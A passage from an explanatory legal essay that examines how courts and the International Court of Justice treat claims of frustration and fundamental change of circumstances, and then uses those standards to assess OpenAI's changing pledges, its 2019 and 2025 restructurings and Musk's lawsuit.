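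American courts mostly agreed. Bix's *COVID Concerns* (2022) concludes that they read the doctrines narrowly and seldom gave parties the relief they hoped for. According to Brach Eichler's *COVID-19 a Year Later*, the shoe company Christian Louboutin argued that its New York store depended on foot traffic that had disappeared. The court held that the store existed and could open, and that a fall in business did not justify ending the lease. Much Shelist's *Pandemic Force Majeure Clauses and Impossibility Doctrine* explains that the restaurant chain Chuck E. Cheese lost because the force majeure clauses in its leases did not cover payments. The law-firm article *Mission Impossible* describes a Delaware case involving Regal, Cineworld's American cinema chain, whose leases expressly put the risk of impossibility on the tenant.

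### The claims that succeeded

The best-known American exception is a Massachusetts decision of February 2021 about a café that Caffè Nero rented in Boston. The state governor had banned indoor dining from March to June 2020, and a Superior Court judge held that the ban had frustrated the purpose of the lease, so no rent was due for those months. He read the lease as permitting takeaway sales only as an addition to a sit-down café, so the company could not switch to takeaway alone. The lease also had a force majeure clause, but he thought it covered performance that had become impossible rather than merely pointless. The judge in the Chuck E. Cheese case had treated a similar clause as decisive.

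Neil Willis, an English bridegroom, had paid £8,800 for a wedding reception at the Offley Place Hotel on 21 March 2020. The hotel cancelled it the day before, when the government announced the closures. A county court judge held that this contract was also frustrated, but used the 1943 Act to let the hotel keep two-thirds of the money for its expenses. Willis therefore paid nearly £5,900 and got nothing, which Mitchell calls "no bargain at all".

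A legal ban was important in both cases, as in most of the Indian ones. White and Peters mention a 1985 case in which an American court excused the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas from delivering military parts to Iran because the US Air Force had ordered it not to. But a ban was not enough by itself. The law had closed both the Boston café and the English cinemas, but only the café was released.

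The outcome depended on which part of the bargain the ban affected. The hotel could not lawfully host the reception it had promised, but no law prevented the cinema tenants from paying their rent. They complained that they were getting less for their money, which English judges treat as the tenant's risk unless the landlord has taken it on. The Massachusetts judge considered what the tenant was paying for, as the court had in *Krell v. Henry*, and American law let him suspend the rent without ending the lease. On similar facts, an English judge would probably have ruled for the landlord.

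Courts sometimes release a party even without a ban. Stephen L. Carter describes a case from the American polio epidemic of 1916, in which an entrepreneur rented a site for a "baby show" and then canceled it. The site's owner sued and lost, because holding the show would have endangered public health. *The Social Cost of Contract* (Hoffman and Hwang, 2021) collects cases in which courts have protected people who broke a contract to avoid harming others. This principle gives little help to a tenant who owes rent, because paying rent does not spread disease.

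None of these successful claims depended on expense. An AI lab that says it cannot raise enough money under its old commitments has usually not been ordered to break them, and keeping them would not endanger the public as the baby show would have. Under the courts' standard, applied as an analogy rather than as law, the lab's position is closer to Louboutin's than to the hotel's.

### An office without its occupant

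The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, had a better argument than the shops and cinemas because its loss was permanent. It had leased offices in London's Canary Wharf until 2039, with no right to leave early. After the United Kingdom voted to leave the EU, the EU moved the agency to Amsterdam. The High Court still held the agency to its lease in the *Canary Wharf* case.

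The agency argued that, as an EU body, it would no longer have the legal capacity to use a headquarters outside the EU. Brexit would then have worked like a ban on using the building. But the judge found that the agency could still use or dispose of the building and pay the rent.

The agency also argued, as Henry had in *Krell*, that the parties shared a purpose, in this case to provide the agency with a headquarters. Mr Justice Marcus Smith thought the lease was the outcome "not of a common purpose but of rival negotiations driven by different objectives". Mitchell objects that this treats all commercial landlords and tenants as adversaries, whatever their actual relationship. Her objection has some force, because a landlord who fits out a building for a particular occupant knows why the occupant wants it. But the landlord had not agreed to share the risk that the agency would have to move,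 and the lease allowed the agency to reduce its loss by letting the space to someone else. The agency later sublet the offices to the office-sharing company WeWork and remained liable to its landlord for the rent.

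## Has the International Court of Justice ever released a state because circumstances changed?

Neither the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, nor its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, has ever accepted that changed circumstances ended a treaty. The judges examined the argument closely in disputes over customs zones, fishing limits and a pair of dams, and the state that relied on it lost each time.

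There are too few cases to calculate a success rate like the one for the Indian courts, so the Court's reasons are more useful than the count. States appear before the Court only if they have agreed to its jurisdiction, and a government whose treaty has really lost its basis can often renegotiate it, or finds that the other side also wants to drop it.

### The treaty rule

Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the doctrine, which lawyers also call *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing thus". A state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were "an essential basis of the consent of the parties", and the change radically transforms "the extent of obligations still to be performed" (FCDO, 1980).

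A state cannot use the rule to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, and it cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. The second exception serves the same purpose as the English requirement that neither party be at fault.

Like Lord Radcliffe's "radically different" test, Article 62 compares what remains to be done with what was promised, but it is stricter. It requires the old circumstances to have been the basis of the parties' consent, a condition that Radcliffe did not separately impose and that is closer to the "foundation of the contract" in *Krell v. Henry*. It also excludes any change the parties foresaw, whereas English judges treat foresight as one factor among several.

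A treaty also does not end automatically. Under Articles 65 and 66 of the Convention, a state that wants to leave must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must try to settle the dispute peacefully. If they have not settled it after a further 12 months, either side can take it to a conciliation commission, which can only make proposals. The state can also choose to suspend the treaty instead. In *Davis Contractors*, Lord Morton's difficulty was that nobody could name the day the contract ended. That should not arise with a treaty, because a state has to announce its claim.

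Article 61 covers impossibility separately. It applies to the "permanent disappearance or destruction" of an object needed to carry out the treaty, which is roughly the situation in the burnt music hall.

### Customs posts around Geneva

After Napoleon's defeat, treaties of 1815 and 1816 moved the French and Sardinian customs lines back from the Swiss border near Geneva, creating duty-free zones around the city. A century later, France wanted its customs posts on the border and argued, among other things, that the treaties had lapsed because circumstances had changed so much. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected that argument in the *Case of the Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932).

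France relied mainly on Switzerland's introduction of federal customs duties in 1849. It argued that the canton of Geneva had been practically a free-trade area in 1815, so the canton and the zones had formed a single economic unit, which the duties destroyed.

The judges found no proof that the Powers had created the zones because Geneva charged no duties. The treaties did not mention it. The Swiss representative had raised the point only once in 1815, in an unsuccessful request that France withdraw its customs posts along the whole frontier from Basle to Geneva. Geneva did charge duties then, though very small ones. The judges also refused to assume that the Powers had wanted the zones to last only while Swiss duties stayed low, because an arrangement that a tariff increase could end would have been "much too precarious" for a part of the European settlement.

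France's own conduct also counted against it. In 1860, eleven years after the event that had supposedly ended the treaties, France created a much larger free zone that included the Sardinian one, and kept it for more than sixty years. In 1919 its embassy in Berne wrote that France was still obliged to respect two of the old zones. The judges considered other changes, such as better transport and Geneva's different food needs, irrelevant because the Powers had been thinking mainly about the region's geography.

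Since France lost on the facts, the judges did not decide whether the doctrine was a rule of international law at all.

### Fifty miles off Iceland

In 1961 Britain and Iceland settled a fishing dispute. Britain recognised an exclusive Icelandic zone of 12 nautical miles, and its ships could keep fishing in parts of the outer six miles for three more years. Iceland said it would keep working for a wider zone, and agreed that any dispute about a wider zone would go to the Court. When Iceland announced a 50-mile zone, Britain sued. Iceland refused to take part in the case, and wrote that the 1961 agreement had ended and that its people's vital interests were at stake.

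The judges therefore had to reconstruct Iceland's case from its letters and official statements. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973), the International Court of Justice accepted that international law recognizes the doctrine, a question the 1932 judgment had left open, and said that Article 62 largely codifies existing custom.

Iceland also argued that the law had changed. By 1971 many states, including Britain, claimed a 12-mile fishing zone, so Iceland had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in return for a zone it could now have claimed without giving anything up. Its prime minister told parliament that the government would probably not have made the agreement had it known how the law would develop. The Court accepted that this motive might have disappeared, but the agreement was also meant to settle disputes over any later extension, and that purpose remained.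 Iceland had also already received its benefits under the agreement, and the judges thought it would be "particularly inadmissible" to let a state keep such benefits and drop what it had given in exchange. Judge Wright had made the same objection to the shipowner in *Transatlantic*.

Iceland also argued that modern trawlers threatened the fish on which its economy depended. Britain replied that the fleets had fewer ships and that the yearly catch of bottom-living fish had changed little since 1960. The Court did not decide who was right, because even a real danger to the fish could not affect a promise to let judges hear the dispute. It mentioned the traditional view that a change is fundamental if it endangers a state's existence or vital development, but did not have to apply it.

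Near the end of the judgment, the Court says that a change must have increased the burden of an obligation so much that performance becomes "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". A heavier burden is therefore relevant only if it changes what the state has to do. This makes it harder for a state to argue that a tenfold rise in the expense of a treaty is in itself a change in the "extent" of its obligations, the term used in Article 62. The Court's test is very close to what the Law Lords said about the builder in *Davis Contractors*.

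That passage had little effect on the outcome. The only obligation at issue was to appear before the Court, and that obligation had "remained precisely what it was" in 1961, so the judges did not have to say how heavy a burden would need to be to release a state. They upheld their jurisdiction by 14 votes to one. On the same day, they did so again by the same majority in the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (Federal Republic of Germany v. Iceland)* (1973).

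### Two dams on the Danube

The International Court of Justice tested the doctrine most fully in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist states, agreed to build a system of locks on the Danube, with works at Gabčíkovo in Slovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. They would jointly own the main works and operate them as one system to produce electricity, control floods and improve navigation.

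Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it. Czechoslovakia had already spent heavily, and it began to build a substitute, known as Variant C, on its own territory. Hungary tried to end the treaty by giving notice on 19 May 1992, to take effect six days later. That October, Czechoslovakia dammed the river and took between 80 and 90 per cent of the water for its own canal.

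The treaty had no clause on termination, so Hungary needed a ground for ending it in general international law. The Vienna Convention did not strictly apply, because both states had ratified it only after signing the 1977 treaty, but the Court treated the Convention's rules on ending treaties as largely customary law. Hungary listed several changes that it considered fundamental when taken together.

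The first was political. Hungary argued that the treaty had been a "vehicle" for socialist integration, which had since disappeared, and that both countries had suddenly become market economies. The Court agreed that politics had mattered in 1977, but the treaty was about energy, floods and shipping. The Court found that political conditions were not linked closely enough to those purposes to be an essential basis of consent, and that the same was true of the economic system.

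This reasoning is open to criticism, because a communist government probably would not have signed the same treaty with a capitalist neighbour, and two states' joint ownership of a power system suited planned economies well. But even if Hungary would not have signed in other circumstances, the treaty did not necessarily depend on them, since the river still flooded and people still needed electricity.

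Second, Hungary argued that the project had become less economic. The judges accepted that its expected profitability might have looked lower in 1992 than in 1977, but they found nothing in the record showing that it was bound to fall so far that the parties' obligations "would have been radically transformed as a result".

That sentence leaves the possibility open. The judges found Hungary's evidence of reduced profitability insufficient, but they did not call profitability irrelevant or give a figure for what would have been enough. Still, it is hard to see how lower profits alone could transform the obligation. Hungary had promised to build certain works, and those works would have been the same however well the electricity sold. If construction costs had risen a hundredfold, Hungary would have had a better case, but it would still have had to show that building had become an essentially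 different undertaking.

The third change Hungary cited, and its best argument, was new knowledge about the environment. Hungary said that new science and new law had turned a treaty consistent with protecting nature into "a prescription for environmental disaster". The Court replied that these developments were not "completely unforeseen". Three articles of the treaty required both states to protect water quality, nature and fishing, and left the methods to a joint plan the states could revise. They could have used those articles to account for the new knowledge.

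A treaty that can adapt is therefore harder to escape, because the parties have already agreed on how to deal with change. The price and time clauses in *Davis Contractors* weakened the builder's case for a similar reason. Hungary could fairly answer that the articles helped only if the other side was willing to negotiate, but the Court found that each government had made negotiation harder. Czechoslovakia refused to stop work, and Hungary would not study the environmental effects until work stopped.

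The judges found that the changes, individually or together, did not radically transform the obligations. They added that the negative wording of Article 62 shows that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

Hungary's other arguments also failed. Necessity, a kind of emergency defence, can excuse a state for not performing a treaty, but the treaty is only dormant, and the duty to perform it revives when the emergency ends. Hungary also argued that Czechoslovakia had breached the treaty through Variant C, its diversion of the river, but Hungary had given notice of termination five months before the diversion and had breached the treaty first. The Court also rejected Hungary's argument that a treaty both sides had broken could not survive, because it thought that letting one state cancel a treaty on that ground, when both had largely carried it out at great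 cost, would set a disturbing precedent.

According to the United Nations press release *International Court of Justice Delivers Judgement on Dispute Between Hungary and Slovakia* (1997), the Court called on the two countries to carry out the treaty "while taking account of the factual situation that has developed since 1989". That qualification helped Hungary a good deal. The judges recognised that Gabčíkovo had been running for nearly five years, that the Nagymaros dam had not been built, and that there was no longer any point in building it, since both sides had given up the plan to generate power at peak hours. Hungary lost its argument on changed circumstances and remained bound by the treaty and liable for the harm it had caused, but it did not have to build the dam.

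### A state short of money

The Danube judgment also contains the Court's most direct statement about lack of money, though it concerns Article 61, on impossibility, rather than Article 62. Hungary had argued that the "object" of the treaty, a joint investment compatible with the environment, had permanently disappeared. To test this broad reading, the judges looked at what the states negotiating the Vienna Convention in 1968 had intended.

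Some delegates had proposed that Article 61 should also cover a state that cannot make certain payments "because of serious financial difficulties". The other states accepted that such difficulties might mean a state did no legal wrong by failing to pay, but not that they were a ground for ending or suspending a treaty. The Court concluded that the conference had deliberately chosen a narrow rule. It did not have to settle whether "object" could include a legal arrangement, because the 1977 arrangement still existed and because the joint project had originally stalled when Hungary failed to build its part.

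Hungary did not argue that it lacked money, so the judges did not rule on a bankrupt state. The passage also leaves open whether a financial crisis could be a fundamental change under Article 62, which has its own conditions. But it does mean that a state cannot claim impossibility because it is short of money. This is a little more lenient than the American rule that held the Savoy Hilton's operator to its garage contract, because a state in crisis may owe nothing for failing to pay while the crisis lasts, though it must still keep its promise once it has the money.

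### Wine from Serbia

The doctrine has come closest to judicial success in another court. According to Quimbee's student brief, *Firma A. Racke GmbH & Co. v. Hauptzollamt Mainz*, Racke imported Serbian wine into Germany at a reduced tariff under a 1980 cooperation agreement between the European Economic Community and Yugoslavia. When Yugoslavia fell apart in war, the Community suspended the agreement's trade concessions in November 1991. Racke then had to pay the full duty, and argued that the suspension broke international law.

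A German court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Communities in Luxembourg, which upheld the suspension in *A. Racke GmbH & Co. v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1998). According to Kokott and Hoffmeister's paper of the same name, the court held that the Council, the body of member governments that had adopted the suspension, had not violated the customary rules on changed circumstances.

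The judges asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error in applying the rules, which they thought too complex and imprecise for them to decide for themselves whether the war met the conditions of Article 62. A government that passes this test may still be wrong. The claimant was also a wine importer, and Yugoslavia, the other party to the agreement, was not there to defend it.

Even so, the reasoning is more generous than the International Court of Justice's. Racke pointed out that trade was continuing and that the Community could easily have kept granting the lower tariff. The European Court of Justice replied that a fundamental change does not have to make performance impossible, and that there was no point in granting preferences to stimulate trade while Yugoslavia was breaking up. This is close to frustration of purpose. The facts also favoured the Community, because Yugoslavia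 was at war and dissolving, and a trade agreement depends on peace much more directly than Hungary and Czechoslovakia's dam project depended on socialism. The Community had also suspended only its concessions, which it could restore later.

### Suspension without a judge

States more often invoke the doctrine with no court involved. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft that NATO members and the Soviet bloc could keep in Europe. Russia stopped applying it in 2007, citing exceptional circumstances that affected its security, and withdrew in November 2023. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, but had no clause on suspension, so NATO members that wanted to suspend it in response needed a ground in general international law. The United States said that Russia's withdrawal and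 its war against Ukraine had changed circumstances essential to the parties' consent and had radically transformed their obligations, a statement that follows the wording of Article 62 almost exactly.

Their case was unusually strong, because limits on one side's weapons make little sense once the main state on the other side is free to build as many as it likes. But no judge examined it, and Russia had little reason to object because it had already left. When governments decide such questions themselves, outsiders can find it hard to tell a good claim from a convenient one. Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* considers the doctrine for states that leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. The paper calls the rule well established, but usable "only in exceptional circumstances".

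### Promises to the whole world

All these cases concern agreements, in which each side gave something. A state can also bind itself by a public statement that nobody has accepted or given anything in return for. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974, the French president and his ministers publicly announced that France would move to underground testing after that year's series. That December, the Court ruled in the *Nuclear Tests* cases that these statements bound France, so there was no longer a dispute to decide.

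The Court said that for a declaration to bind a state, the state must have intended to be bound and spoken publicly, but no other state has to reply or give anything in return. The Court would read such a promise narrowly, but it did not read France's as relying on "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". Six of the 15 judges dissented. Critics have long suspected that the majority found a legal promise in what France meant as a statement of policy to avoid ruling on whether the tests were lawful. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. The Court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

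The judgment did not say when a state may take back such a promise. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted the Vienna Convention, addressed the question in its 2006 Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. Under Principle 10, a state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Anyone judging whether a revocation is arbitrary should consider any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

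Under Article 62, a state that meets the conditions may leave a treaty however much the other side has relied on it. Under Principle 10, the change in circumstances is instead weighed together with the other side's reliance on the declaration. The principle does not specify how to balance the two, and no international court has yet released a state from a declaration on this basis.

The principle applies only to states, so it creates no legal duty for a company. But it is a better standard than contract law for judging an AI lab's public pledge, because the lab also made its promise to everyone at once. When a lab withdraws a pledge, observers can ask whether it reserved a right to change its mind, who acted on the pledge, and what has changed since.

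## What did OpenAI promise, and what did it say its need for capital had changed?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, changed its legal structure in 2019 and again in 2025. Both times it said its mission needed far more money than its founders had imagined. To judge that argument, we need to know what OpenAI had promised, to whom, and what it knew about the cost when it made those promises.

### The nonprofit and its billion dollars

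OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company. Its goal was to develop AI in the way most likely to help everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it aimed to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would share any patents with the world and strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. It called the outcome uncertain, but believed "the goal and the structure are right".

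The nonprofit form had been part of the idea for months. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes the later restructuring, quotes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to Elon Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" set up so that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders had chosen this form "to marshal private resources bound by strong commitments to the public good". On that account, the nonprofit form was part of the reason to donate to OpenAI.

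Altman, Musk, Amazon's cloud division and several other funders had together committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. In a December post, OpenAI (2024) said it had received $137 million in cash donations and a little over $100 million in computing credits and discounts. Together these were about a quarter of the pledge.

In its April 2025 answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) blamed him for the shortfall in the $1 billion pledge, calling it a commitment that "he'd made" and that was "never satisfied—not even close". In 2015, though, it had credited the pledge to all the funders jointly. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Musk had said they should announce the figure, and that he gave less than $45 million while other donors gave more than $90 million. Whoever was at fault, part of OpenAI's early shortage came from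 donors who did not pay, which is a different problem from research that costs more than expected.

### The Charter and the capped profit

By 2017 the founders were fighting over who should control OpenAI and how it should raise capital to train ever larger models (Fortune, 2025). Musk left the board in February 2018.

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it meant "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty" (a duty to act in someone else's interest) "is to humanity". It also wrote, "We anticipate needing to marshal substantial resources to fulfill our mission", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. OpenAI had therefore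 already foreseen that the work would be expensive, though it gave no figure.

In the Charter, OpenAI also committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The clause has no exception for cost or investors' interests, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which projects qualify.

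OpenAI (2019) announced on 11 March that it had decided to "scale much faster than we'd planned" and would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. It found no existing legal form that would let it raise capital without abandoning its mission, so it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

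All of the company's investors and employees signed agreements that its obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a stake in the company, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI hoped the structure would last until it had completed the mission, but it also reserved a right it had not mentioned in 2015, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It said it was committed "legally and personally" to the mission itself, which this flexibility did not cover.

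In 2024 OpenAI said that its 2019 estimate of the cost of building AGI was "on the order of $10B". Even the full 2015 pledge would have covered only a tenth of that. The new company first raised a little over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI had also planned to focus on technology and work out how to earn a return only after building safe AGI. By 2020 it needed to show investors some revenue, so it built its first product.

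### The plan of 2024 and the retreat of 2025

OpenAI made its fullest argument on 27 December 2024. It said that major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, which showed "what it will really take" to pursue the mission. "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined", it wrote, and investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also said that its board could not directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

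It proposed to solve this by turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm that must balance its shareholders' interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public benefit. This corporation would "run and control" the business, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

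In December 2024 OpenAI wanted to issue ordinary shares and to free the company from the nonprofit's control. On 5 May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it gave up the second aim. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control and that this "will not change". The company still planned to replace the profit cap with ordinary shares.

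OpenAI's reasons had also changed. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many strong competitors, an argument more about rivals than about cost. He also said that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services "broadly available to all of humanity". The $10 billion estimate had been for building AGI, so some of the increase reflects a larger undertaking. A research lab with no products does not need computers to serve hundreds of millions of users.

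OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new corporation, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's risks, and wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

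SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made $22.5 billion of investment conditional on the restructuring. OpenAI also contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). That contract is 25 times what OpenAI had once thought it would have to raise to build AGI, although it also covers the computing used to serve customers. By the spring of 2026, investors valued the company at $852 billion. That April, Altman admitted in *Our principles* (2026) that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looked weird, and defended it as a way to spread prosperity.

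### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general had so much influence because OpenAI began as a charity. It is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began her review in October 2024, when the plan became news, and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and Rob Bonta of California eventually agreed not to object, on certain conditions.

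The Delaware terms and the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) overlap heavily. The nonprofit Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The corporation has the same mission as the Foundation and must use the Charter's principles to pursue it. On safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board.

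California also obtained annual public reports and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. Unlike the statements of 2015 and 2018, the memorandum is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone. Any dispute goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The guarantee of control is weaker than it sounds. It lasts "so long as" the Foundation holds a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board can choose to give up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. The terms require a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only the Foundation by the end of October 2026. In June 2026 OpenAI still described that as a future step.

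Not For Private Gain compares the deal with the previous arrangement and concludes that the Charter survived, including its stop-and-assist clause, but that the nonprofit will no longer govern AGI once someone builds it.

The clause's status has since become less clear. Altman's April 2026 principles do not mention it, and he did not say whether they replace the Charter. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in June, with the clause intact. Under one of the new principles, "adaptability", Altman wrote that OpenAI will change its positions as it learns more and will be open about "when, how, and why".

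### Four promises

OpenAI has made four promises, about its purpose, its legal form, its freedom from having to earn returns for investors, and its openness. It has changed them at different times, and different people can enforce each one.

A company's public mission statement is not ordinarily a contract, because nobody gives anything in exchange for it, and a member of the public who believed it has no claim. Donors, however, gave OpenAI money for a charitable purpose, and the law requires a charity to use its assets for that purpose.

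The purpose, to benefit humanity, therefore has the firmest legal basis. It is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the attorneys general can go to court over it. The 2019 agreements gave OpenAI a contractual right to put the mission ahead of its investors, and the 2025 memorandum gave California one as well. But it is hard to say what would break this promise, since almost any successful AI company can claim to be benefiting humanity. The 2015 goal also included being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which the Charter's version leaves out. OpenAI says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". That may be true of the benefit to humanity, but freedom from the need for financial return was a second promise.

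OpenAI's promise about its legal form began as a public statement that the structure was right. OpenAI can say it has kept part of that promise, since the nonprofit exists and controls the business. But in 2015 the nonprofit was the whole organisation, and now nearly all the work happens in a company with outside shareholders. American law generally lets a charity own a business, so creating the company in 2019 did not by itself breach a legal duty. In January 2026 the judge in Musk's lawsuit said it was a question for a jury whether Altman had also promised Musk privately that OpenAI would never convert, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). No jury decided that question. Today the nonprofit's control rests on the agreements with the two states, which can enforce them.

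OpenAI first gave up its promise to operate free of investors' returns. In 2019 it created a company that limited those returns instead, and it wrote the limit into its contracts with investors. The nonprofit benefited from the limit and could have insisted on it, but its board unanimously approved exchanging it for shares. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. If the company does moderately well, ordinary shares are better for the nonprofit because it need not wait until investors have reached their caps. If OpenAI creates the "orders of magnitude" more value that it forecast in 2019, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit almost all of it, while the new one gives it 26% plus whatever the warrant yields. California did not object, on the understanding that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit,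 and it relied on information from OpenAI.

Openness was always OpenAI's most heavily qualified promise. It undertook to share patents, "if any", and to encourage publication. Its original certificate of incorporation said that it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", which gave an attorney general little to cite. The press release, as reprinted at the time in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), said that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible", which is odd, because the word "safely" would help OpenAI. In its Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It did not mention money, although a company that has spent billions on a model has an obvious commercial motive to keep it secret. The need for capital is therefore a poor explanation for the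 reduced openness, at least in OpenAI's own documents.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors usually cannot sue a charity for departing from its purpose, which is a matter for the attorney general. Musk nevertheless sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California in August 2024. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of his 26 claims. One was breach of charitable trust, the legal duty to use assets given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, a claim to recover gains that someone has no right to keep. Microsoft faced a related claim that it had helped with the alleged breach. Musk asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free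 Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

Musk and OpenAI gave different reasons for OpenAI's turn to investors. Musk argued that the founders meant to get rich by turning the charity into a profit-driven business backed by Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit and that advanced AI required billions for computing, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. They also accused Musk of trying to help his own AI company, xAI.

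OpenAI had a good answer to Musk personally. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary, or folding it into his car company, Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). That makes it hard to believe he regarded the nonprofit form as essential in 2015. But his inconsistency does not show that OpenAI used its assets properly, because a charity owes that duty to the public as well as to its donors.

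The jury considered none of this because it decided that Musk had sued too late. Its nine members reached that unanimous verdict in less than two hours on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so he had to show that he could not reasonably have known of the harm before August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI, which had announced its for-profit company in 2019, answered that he should have known much earlier.

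The verdict was only advisory: the jury gave its view of the facts, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She adopted the verdict the same day. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict", she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. She dismissed both claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). The jurors also decided neither the claim against Microsoft nor OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

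No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust or, if it did, whether its need for capital would have excused the breach. The ruling is about Musk's delay in suing, so it does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to his lawsuit. California had expressly reserved its rights in the memorandum.

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His lawyers will have to challenge the judge's ruling, because an advisory verdict has "no standing" with a higher court, according to the jury scholar Shari Diamond in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). In July, reports still described this appeal as something he had vowed to do. xAI had already brought an appeal, but in a separate dispute over trade secrets.

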